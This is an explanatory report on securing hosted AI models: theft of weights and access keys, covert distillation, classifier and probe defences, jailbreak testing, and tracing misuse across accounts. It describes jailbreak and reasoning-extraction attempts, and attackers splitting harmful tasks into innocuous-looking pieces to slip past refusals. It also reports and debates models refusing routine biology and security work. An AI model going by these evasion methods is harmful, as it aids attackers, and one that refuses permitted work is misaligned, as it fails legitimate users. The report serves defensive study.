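- The developer fixed the publication date before the testers had reported. Ask what they could have found that would have changed it.

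## Protecting weights, access keys and accounts from theft

If someone steals a hosted model's weights, the developer can no longer monitor, restrict or withdraw the stolen copy. Theft can be worse than planned publication, because a developer that intends to publish the weights can first filter the training data and test how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for misuse. A hosted model may depend mostly on classifiers and account checks, which don't protect the stolen copy.

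Stealing a model's weights also saves the thief the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and puts the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Most criminals could not steal the weights of a leading model, but access keys and accounts are easier to steal. A criminal who steals one can use the hosted model until somebody notices. A rival company can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers. This helps criminals if the rival then publishes the copy.

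### How weights get out

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Intruders can log in with stolen passwords, exploit flaws in unpatched software, or find a copy left on a less secure server. Insiders may take a bribe, give in to blackmail, or have joined the company in order to steal. Developers also depend on other firms' data centres, equipment and code, so a thief who breaks into a supplier may gain whatever access the supplier has to the developer's systems. The experts disagreed about how feasible some of the more exotic methods are, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

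By 2024, RAND counted one or arguably two cases in which the weights of one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly. These were LLaMA and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed. But the small number of known leaks offers little reassurance, because many national security experts told RAND that most of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

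### The five security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The last column of the table below gives auditors one warning sign for each level.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Sign that a developer falls short |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Nobody can tell who has opened sensitive files |
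| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Nobody can list every copy of the weights |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | One employee can copy the weights without anyone else's approval |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Only software, which an intruder could change, limits how fast data leaves |
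| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The developer claims this level without help from national security agencies |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer that stopped at SL2 would have decent protection against opportunistic criminals but little against a bribed engineer. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, quotes RAND as saying that the robust protection against states required at SL5 is "currently not possible" without help from the national security community.

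RAND did not intend its lists of measures as a complete standard, and a developer may have a good reason to do something differently. An auditor should use the lists to ask questions, but rely more on whether skilled testers have tried and failed to steal the weights. At SL3, RAND recommends hiring an elite outside team, giving it the system's design and code, and having it test what an insider could do.

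### What developers say they meet

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 Security Standard, which aims to prevent theft of model weights, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The company promised strong protection against most attackers, including organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees, but did not promise to stop states that target it specifically. This is close to SL3, except for an important gap in its coverage of insiders. That same month, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, where it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The excluded insiders probably include some of the people best placed to take the weights.

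Anthropic's policy has since become more ambitious. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it now requires protection against insiders and recommends that the whole industry guard against everyone up to the chief executive. It also names SL4. However, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates its advice to the industry from the company's own plans, so recommending a level does not mean Anthropic has reached it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details of current protections to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking those protections.

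Outside estimates roughly agree. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, thought most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but also said that no company states its level publicly. If these estimates are right, the leading developers can stop most criminals but not a determined state.

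Even SL3 may be hard to meet when other companies own the computers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that "corporate espionage teams" must include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also sell access to Claude through their clouds. To keep its promise, Anthropic would have to withstand attacks by companies whose staff have physical access to the machines. The argument may be wrong, but outsiders can't settle it without seeing the contracts and the hardware protections, so an auditor should ask for both.

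### Keeping the weights in

The cheapest defence is to keep few copies of a model's weights and give few people access to them. Most staff need to run the model but don't need to read its weights, so RAND recommends an interface that lets them run it without exposing the weights.

Suppose 200 employees can each copy a model's weights alone, and one person in 500 would steal them for a bribe. The chance that at least one of the 200 would is about 33%. If the developer cuts the number to 20, the chance falls to about 4%. If every copy also needs a second person's approval, a theft requires two willing people among the 20, and the chance falls below 0.1%. A bribed employee might still trick an honest colleague into approving. An auditor should therefore check how often approvers refuse, because if they have approved each of the last thousand requests, they probably aren't reading them.

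Because model weights are large files, developers can also make them harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave their networks. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes limits of this kind. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief could send them out in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. At ten megabits per second, the transfer would take more than 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice. That slower rate is still enough to send text to about 3,000 customers at once, at a hundred tokens a second each. These limits don't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the developer also needs guards and searches at the data centre.

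An intruder who controls the software could turn off a limit set in software, so RAND recommends enforcing the limit in hardware at SL4. RAND also recommends confidential computing where available, which uses chips that protect data even from whoever runs the machine. This is particularly useful for a developer that rents its computers.

### Stolen access keys

An access key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request so that the developer knows whose account to charge. Anyone who copies the key can send requests that are charged to the customer and appear to come from them. Anthropic's September 2026 report says that fraudulent resellers most often get keys that customers have exposed by accident, for example in public code or mobile apps. A thief can sell a stolen key or use it to run attacks.

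Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters stole several such keys during break-ins. They used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, breaking into a French retail chain, probing an identity company and continuing to attack a non-profit they had already breached. Because these criminals can take over a company's cloud systems in three hours, three weeks is a long time for them to have a working key.

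In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used only stolen access keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist rotated between keys so that the requests blended in with their owners' normal traffic. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets, and about 140,000 stolen records included people's political opinions. Banning the accounts would have cut off the customers whose keys had been stolen, while the activist moved on to other keys.

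Nobody broke into Anthropic's own systems in these cases, so much of the prevention was up to its customers. But a developer can set keys to expire, cap spending by default, search public code for exposed keys, and warn a customer whose key is suddenly used for unfamiliar work. Neglect is easy to spot, because old keys still work, nobody has set a spending limit, and the developer learns of thefts from customers who complain about their bills. An auditor could also leave a dummy key in public code and time how long the developer takes to cancel it.

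### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Criminals also want models that developers have not released. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. He tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed.

Another group reportedly succeeded with much less effort. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a few people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. One of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, 2026).

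Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected, but it did not confirm all the details. Nobody reported that weights had been stolen, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), argued that if Mythos were as dangerous as Anthropic implied, failing to detect such access would be "wildly irresponsible". The criticism is fair if Anthropic did learn of the access from a journalist. Anthropic's September report found no malicious hacking with Mythos-class models through August, which fits the claim that the group was only curious. But if Anthropic failed to detect the unauthorised access, it could also have missed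 malicious use.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies. Strict identity checks on customers achieve little if a contractor can get in without them, so an auditor should ask for a list of every account that can reach the restricted model, including those of contractors and test systems, with a named person for each.

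### Copying abilities by distillation

Distillation is an ordinary way to make a smaller model when the original model's developer agrees. Anthropic objects to covert copying on an industrial scale. In its first disclosure, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations*).

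The largest case in the September 2026 report is over nine times that size. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to the Chinese company Alibaba, and says they helped train several of its Qwen models. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 850 each. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

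These attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and wants governments to act against distillation, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

Anthropic looks for accounts that share signs of belonging to the same reseller network and tries to identify the organisation behind them, so that it can act against all of them together. It has also trained classifiers to detect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy of the model. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and Anthropic can require users of suspicious accounts to prove their identity.

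These measures have only partly worked. One company tried more than 12,000 variations on a request for Claude's reasoning, and used the few that succeeded in a larger campaign. Moonshot reportedly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' questions to Claude in ten days. Such traffic is hard to recognise because real people wrote the questions. Another company, SenseTime, bought records of Claude's answers from data vendors, so banning its accounts would not have been enough.

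Safeguards against misuse can also make a model's abilities harder to copy. Researchers at Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, tried to copy hacking skills from Fable but gave up because of its protections. They switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. A developer that protects only its newest model may therefore leave much of the same ability available elsewhere.

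A model trained on another model's answers does not inherit the original service's classifiers, account checks or monitoring, because these are not part of the answers. It might learn some guardrails if the answers include refusals, but a company collecting useful answers has little reason to keep those. The company can, however, add guardrails of its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic's September report says that copying a model's general reasoning can improve dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when few of the collected answers concern those subjects. Outsiders could test these claims by training two copies of a model, one with the collected answers and one without, and comparing what they can do and what they refuse.

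An auditor should ask how many exchanges the developer's largest known case involved before anyone stopped it. If the developer has never found a case, it may not have looked. It is also a bad sign if the developer bans accounts one at a time and never checks whether they share payment details, network addresses or nearly identical requests.

### How much security is worth the cost

Strict security slows research, because engineers get less done when they need a colleague's approval to move a model or can work with the weights only through a narrow interface. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes security teams at AI companies as wanting stronger protection while trying not to delay development. A sceptic could add that few criminals can steal terabytes from a well-defended company, so paying for SL4 mostly keeps out spies. Open-weight models also trail hosted ones at hacking by only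 four to seven months, so stolen weights might give criminals a fairly short head start.

A state that steals a model's weights might share them with contractors or friendly hackers, any of whom could leak them. Intelligence agencies also lose their own secrets. In 2017, WikiLeaks said it had obtained a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools. A leak is far from certain, because a spy agency would have good reason to guard stolen weights closely, but neither the agency nor the developer could recall leaked copies. Capabilities copied through distillation can spread without a leak, because several of the companies Anthropic accuses of distilling its models routinely publish their own models' weights.

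Criminals are also better equipped than when RAND made its estimates in 2024, because the models they can download have become much better at hacking. Defenders have these models too, but a developer that plans its security around what criminals could do in 2024 will probably spend too little on it.

The right level of security depends on the model. A developer has little reason to protect an ordinary translation model as heavily as one rated Critical for hacking. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will require, argues that even SL4 would be too weak for a model that could greatly speed up AI research, because states would make stealing it a top priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) tries to set requirements for SL5 that still let researchers work productively.

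Developers can start with the cheapest measures, such as deleting spare copies and requiring a second approval, and add isolated data centres and special hardware as their models become more dangerous. If a developer rejects a measure as too expensive, an auditor should ask for the estimated cost and delay, and the name of whoever accepted the risk.

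## Blocking harmful requests on a hosted model

The operator of a hosted model can check each request before the user gets an answer, but doing this millions of times a day is difficult. A filter strict enough to stop nearly all attackers will also block many biologists and security engineers, and loosening it enough to leave ordinary customers alone will let some attackers through.

### The layers a request meets

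Guardrails cost almost nothing to run, because they are part of the model, but people who try to defeat them usually can. In Anthropic's tests of a model with no other protection, 86% of jailbreak attempts worked.

Developers add classifiers to screen requests and answers. A classifier on the request can block an obvious attempt to get nerve gas instructions before the model responds, but it has to work without seeing the answer. A classifier on the answer has better evidence because it checks the text as the model produces it, and it can cut off a response partway through.

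A newer kind of detector monitors the model's internal activity. To choose each word, a model computes a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a number learned in training and adds up the results, which gives a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on one open-weight model would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. They average the probe's scores over 16 tokens in training, so that a single odd word does not cause an exchange to be flagged.

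Developers apply stricter rules to biology and hacking, where one failure could cause very serious harm. OpenAI uses a quick classifier to decide whether a conversation is about biology, and only if it is does it run a check that takes more computing power. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. If a request looks like offensive hacking, the service passes it to the older Opus 4.8, and if it looks like dual-use biology, to Opus 5. The user sees a notice in both cases. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

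Anthropic had a reason to be stricter with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In their system card, Anthropic judged that the underlying model fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Passing a blocked request to an older model inconveniences customers less than refusing it. But this protects people only if the older model would help an attacker much less than the new one, so a developer has to test the older model just as carefully.

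### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's present system is based on a method it announced in February 2025. Its staff write a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Anthropic then has a model generate many example conversations from the rules and trains the classifiers on them. When Anthropic finds a new threat or a common false alarm, it can rewrite the rules and retrain the classifiers.

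Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, or 38,000 in every ten million, and added 23.7% to computing costs.

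The 2025 system judged requests and answers separately. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, replaced this with a single classifier that considers both together, because an answer that seems harmless alone may not seem so when read with the question. The new classifier was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. They then added a first check that used less compute and passed only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. In the final version, this first check was a probe.

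Paid outside testers attacked each design with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk" weakness if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused |
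|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a better one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design greatly reduced the added cost, to only about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

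The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic reports, which compares 0.050% with the 0.38% from 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that rate to 0.050% is about a third.

The evidence that the final design is harder to break is also weaker than it looks. If it were as easy to break as the older design, testers making 198,000 attempts would have found about four high-risk weaknesses on average, but about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. The final design is probably harder to break, but measuring by how much will take more testing.

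### Ten attackers in ten million conversations

Attackers are so rare that even an excellent filter will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 10 of a service's 10 million conversations are malicious, and its filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The filter will probably catch all ten malicious conversations, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct.

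A slightly better filter doesn't help much. To have only ten false alarms for ten real ones, the developer would need a filter that wrongly flags just one innocent conversation in a million.

A second stage helps much more, provided it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a slower, more accurate classifier checks every conversation the first one flagged, and also recognises 99% of malicious ones.

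| Set-up | Conversations the second stage must check | Malicious ones blocked, of 10 | Innocent ones blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | None | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| Second stage wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms | About 10,000 | 9.8 | 100 |
| Second stage wrongly confirms half of false alarms | About 10,000 | 9.8 | 5,000 |

The last row shows what happens when both classifiers make mistakes on the same inputs, such as a homework question that names a virus. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which is a good reason to combine a probe with a classifier. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often, so it should not make the final decision on them.

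A second stage also lets the developer set the first to flag exchanges more readily, because a flag leads only to another check. In a month-long trial on real traffic ending on January 1, 2026, Anthropic's probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. At those rates, 10 million exchanges would lead to about 550,000 second-stage checks and 5,000 refusals. If only ten of the 10 million exchanges were malicious, at least 499 of every 500 refusals would affect an innocent person.

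A developer can tolerate many false alarms if each one leads only to a weaker answer or a request to rephrase. If it banned everyone its classifiers flagged, it would lose hundreds of honest customers for each attacker, so closing an account takes more evidence, such as a pattern of similar requests.

The example overstates the filter's effectiveness because it assumes each attacker tries only once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. They would also set off dozens of alerts, but these help only if someone checks them. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those in biology, to make this kind of probing more expensive, but biologists whose requests it blocks by mistake also have to pay.

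### How long experts need

UK AISI also tests safeguards by having its own experts attack them. They look for universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a subject. By December 2025, AISI had found one in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Some systems now take much longer to jailbreak. AISI's experts tried to get two leading models, released six months apart, to comply with requests about biological misuse. They succeeded with the older model in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

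The seven-hour figure applies to one well-defended system in one well-defended subject. Xander Davies of AISI reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that defeating safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Safeguards on some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to defeat, while those on others took about five hours. A fraudster may therefore face much weaker protection than a would-be bioterrorist using the same service.

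AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. Resistance depends mainly on how much work the company puts into its defences, so a company with weak safeguards could improve them without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

Paid bug-finding programmes recruit a wider range of attackers than a government institute can employ. In one programme for Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, participants found one universal jailbreak. In later tests by Cunningham and colleagues, testers found four against the older design, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the single classifier, after 100 hours. High-risk weaknesses in the first two-stage design took an average of 33 hours to find. In about 1,736 hours of testing, testers found one high-risk weakness in the final design, which took 30 hours to find and was not universal.

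The 27-hour average comes from the testers' own reports, and the payment rules and questions changed during testing, so small differences mean little. Results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the first two-stage design, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

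The seven hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak are a serious obstacle for an impulsive amateur but a minor one for a criminal gang. If the expert shares the jailbreak, others can use it within minutes. The operator of a hosted service can fix the weakness, so the time between a report and a fix matters about as much as the time an attacker needs, and an auditor should ask for both.

The June 2026 dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak shows why severity also matters. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the Amazon researchers' findings (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic had chosen to share the findings with her, but she was judging them firsthand.

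CAISI reviewed the updated safeguards before the US government lifted its export controls (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*). Anthropic opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks related to hacking, began setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock, and started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for rating jailbreaks (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*). A scale agreed in advance would have been useful in June, when Anthropic and the government were arguing about how serious the jailbreak was and the service was already switched off.

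The safeguards are unlikely to become unbreakable. Anthropic said during the dispute that it suspected perfect resistance was "not currently possible for any model provider", and that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, according to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models After US Bans Use*.

### Five biology cases

Blocking harmful requests depends on being able to tell which requests are malicious. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes five biology cases in which even its own investigators could not be sure.

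| Work | Beneficial use | Harmful use | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application on chikungunya virus | Vaccines and treatments | A virus that spreads more easily and evades immunity | Blocked it |
| Plans to study how bird flu adapts to mammals | Early warning of a pandemic strain | Creating such a strain | Kept the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Grant application on orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family | Weakening a virus | Preserving or strengthening the same ability | Allowed it |
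| Catalogue and redesign of animal venoms | Painkillers and antidepressants | Paralysing agents | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesign of several toxins | Medicines | New toxic agents | Mostly allowed it |

In May 2026, somebody asked Claude to help write a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain and fever for weeks or months. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, and it can help scientists design vaccines. Anthropic's classifier blocked every exchange, but Anthropic investigated further because the applicants, who appeared to be civilians, planned to do the work at a military research institute.

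Anthropic's investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Because the blocks annoyed these customers, the platform's developers had started sending sensitive requests to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the other companies and the authorities, but the operator was back within days. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit documents that now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain of function.

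The classifier worked as intended here, but the project went ahead anyway. The block probably achieved more in the bird flu case. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two older models, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help. A stronger model might have given expert advice.

The orthopoxvirus application is the hardest to judge. Its stated aim was to find genes whose removal makes a virus less harmful, but the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to keep those genes working. Opus 5 drafted the entire application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. Opus 5 also now answers the biology questions that Fable's classifiers divert, so a user whose question is diverted still has a capable research assistant.

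Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. Some people working on a weapon may not know it. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian work.

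No classifier can settle such cases from the text of a request, because the text would be the same whether the purpose was legitimate or harmful. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for vetted users. But the people in these cases seem to have been genuine scientists at established institutions, and some would pass an identity check, so reviewers would also have to ask who funds the work and where it will take place.

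David Stiefel, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026), praises Anthropic for publishing evidence in a debate that often relies on hypotheticals. He finds it most encouraging that the company detected and disrupted the attempts, though "disrupted" overstates what happened in the chikungunya case. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, which protects the scientists but means outsiders have to take its account largely on trust.

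### Complaints of overblocking

Biologists often run into the same classifiers while doing routine work. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, bede.im, 2026) describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 how a soap-like plant compound helps to remove human DNA from patients' samples. The model refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek. Quick, an expert in the method, graded DeepSeek's best answer, which cost five cents, at 85%. Kimi K3's best answer also scored 85%, and Opus 5's scored 75%.

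That result comes from one question and one judge, but larger tests have found similar results. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested models on both routine laboratory tasks and invented threats. Models refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the threats, depending on the model and the software around it. When asked to do a task directly, models refused legitimate research more often than the threats. LatchBio sells software to biologists, so it has an interest in fewer refusals. Still, the result makes sense if the classifiers react mainly to alarming topics, since a realistic threat need not sound alarming.

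Security engineers have similar complaints. The day after Fable 5's release, Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that the model was refusing customers' harmless questions, a problem that had already annoyed security researchers after earlier releases. Anthropic tells Fable users to expect "high fallback rates" in security work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the blocks also kept several independent organisations from fully evaluating Fable 5, because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8.

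Anthropic replies that it overblocked on purpose. Its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" to make disguised harmful ones less likely to get through. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months (Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026)). In August it rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In its own tests, this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Most of the gain went to patients, students and doctors. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic admits that Fable is still not usable for professional biology research.

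Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, defends the tradeoff in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that if Fable passes 5% of someone's requests to Opus, the practical alternative was to have Opus answer all of them. This is a good answer to people who want the newest model for general work, but it is less comforting for a virologist, who gets the older model for nearly all her important requests.

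Developers can reduce overblocking without obviously giving up protection. SecureBio measures both with 542 questions. Models should refuse the most dangerous questions for everyone, answer risky research questions only for vetted users, and always answer 144 harmless questions, some of them borderline (SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*). Between October 29 and November 5, 2026, the share of harmless questions that Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it continued to refuse about 99% of the hazardous ones (SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026)).

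A hosted model's safeguards can weaken or strengthen after release. Over about a month, Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous questions fell from 88.5% to about 80%, though it answered nearly all the harmless ones throughout. Refusals of hazardous questions by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had earlier risen from 46% to 74%, apparently because Google added or tightened a classifier. A safety report written at launch would not have included these changes, so developers should repeat such tests regularly and publish refusal rates for both hazardous and harmless questions.

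Developers should test the best open-weight models on the questions they block. If several of those models answer a routine laboratory question well, refusing it gives the public very little protection and sends an honest biologist to a model whose developer cannot see how people use it. The case for blocking is much stronger when the hosted model can provide information that the open-weight models can't.

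## Detecting misuse after deployment and responding to it

Some harmful requests get past even a good filter. The operator of a hosted model can still find the people who sent them, close their accounts and warn their targets. To do this, the operator needs records of past conversations and people to study them, because one conversation rarely contains enough evidence.

### Why reviewing single conversations fails

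In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an Iranian hacker who built tools for spying on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the hacker's openly malicious requests, but it refused less consistently when the hacker broke the work into pieces that each looked like ordinary web development. Thousands of honest programmers ask for a login page or a program that takes screenshots, so a reviewer who saw only one piece would have had no reason to object. The hacker also spread the work over free accounts in 16 single-user organisations.

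A group in northern Yemen split up its work on three missile programmes in a similar way and hid what the software was for. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all of them. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was using Claude to work out why.

When someone spreads misuse across several AI providers, no single provider can see the whole pattern. The dating-app studio, for example, used models from three companies in its fraud. A Chinese-speaking hacker used both Claude Code and DeepSeek in break-ins across four countries, according to *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026). If one company bans such a person, they can continue with the other company's model.

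People who misuse a model may also return with new accounts. One man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. A reviewer who looked only at the 29th would have seen a new customer with no history of misuse.

### From the first signal to the ban

The Bangladeshi operation's software always requested 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image descriptions. A Kenyan operator who faked grassroots political support ordered posts in batches of exactly 50. A developer can use fixed formats like these to link accounts that have different names and payment cards. Anthropic says it has built detectors for both operators' habits.

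Some links between accounts are weak. Anthropic noticed that two Chinese surveillance operations used the same exit point of a commercial VPN (a service that hides a user's location). Many unrelated customers may share an exit point, so such a link justifies a closer look but not a ban. Strong links can reveal accounts that would pass any review of their content. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers building software for attack drones, and eight had done only ordinary freelance work.

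A human investigator then has to work out what the accounts are for, often by looking outside the service. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that started with AI-written social media posts and led to a supposed Israeli think tank, a website of copied academic work and a country ranking that flattered Russia.

Tips from outsiders also help developers detect misuse. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after OpenAI warned it about someone who kept returning to ChatGPT. Anthropic found a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic through All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. The project also confirmed who was involved.

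Investigators must then decide when to act. Banning the first account they find warns its owner before they have found the rest, but waiting lets the harm continue. A week's wait may be worthwhile for fake news that nobody reads, but when someone is inside a hospital's network, investigators should ban the accounts they have found and keep looking.

The developer should next find out why its safeguards failed. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request but complied when the user asked again. In another, it complied over many sessions. Anthropic is using these failures to improve its safeguards and training, and it recently launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Anthropic also reports that its study of 832 banned accounts led it to extend its probes to the behaviour of the riskiest users. A developer can test such fixes by replaying the original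 conversations, along with similar harmless ones.

Warning victims may be more urgent than banning the account responsible. A company can cancel its login tokens, for example, but only if it knows a thief has copied them. Anthropic contacted victims of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. In the dating-app case, it gave Apple and Google details that could identify the apps' publishers and told the other AI companies how the studio had used their models.

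### A Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006

Anthropic numbers the groups it catches, and it links one of them, GTG-20006, to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The members of GTG-20006 were apparently spies rather than criminals, but a developer would respond to a criminal gang in much the same way.

The group used AI at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its agents also tested its malware against security products and rebuilt any that was detected until it no longer was. The human operators stepped in mostly to adjust the instructions.

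Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations among the group's targets, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone parts and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a North African government agency. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, which let it steer guests towards malware.

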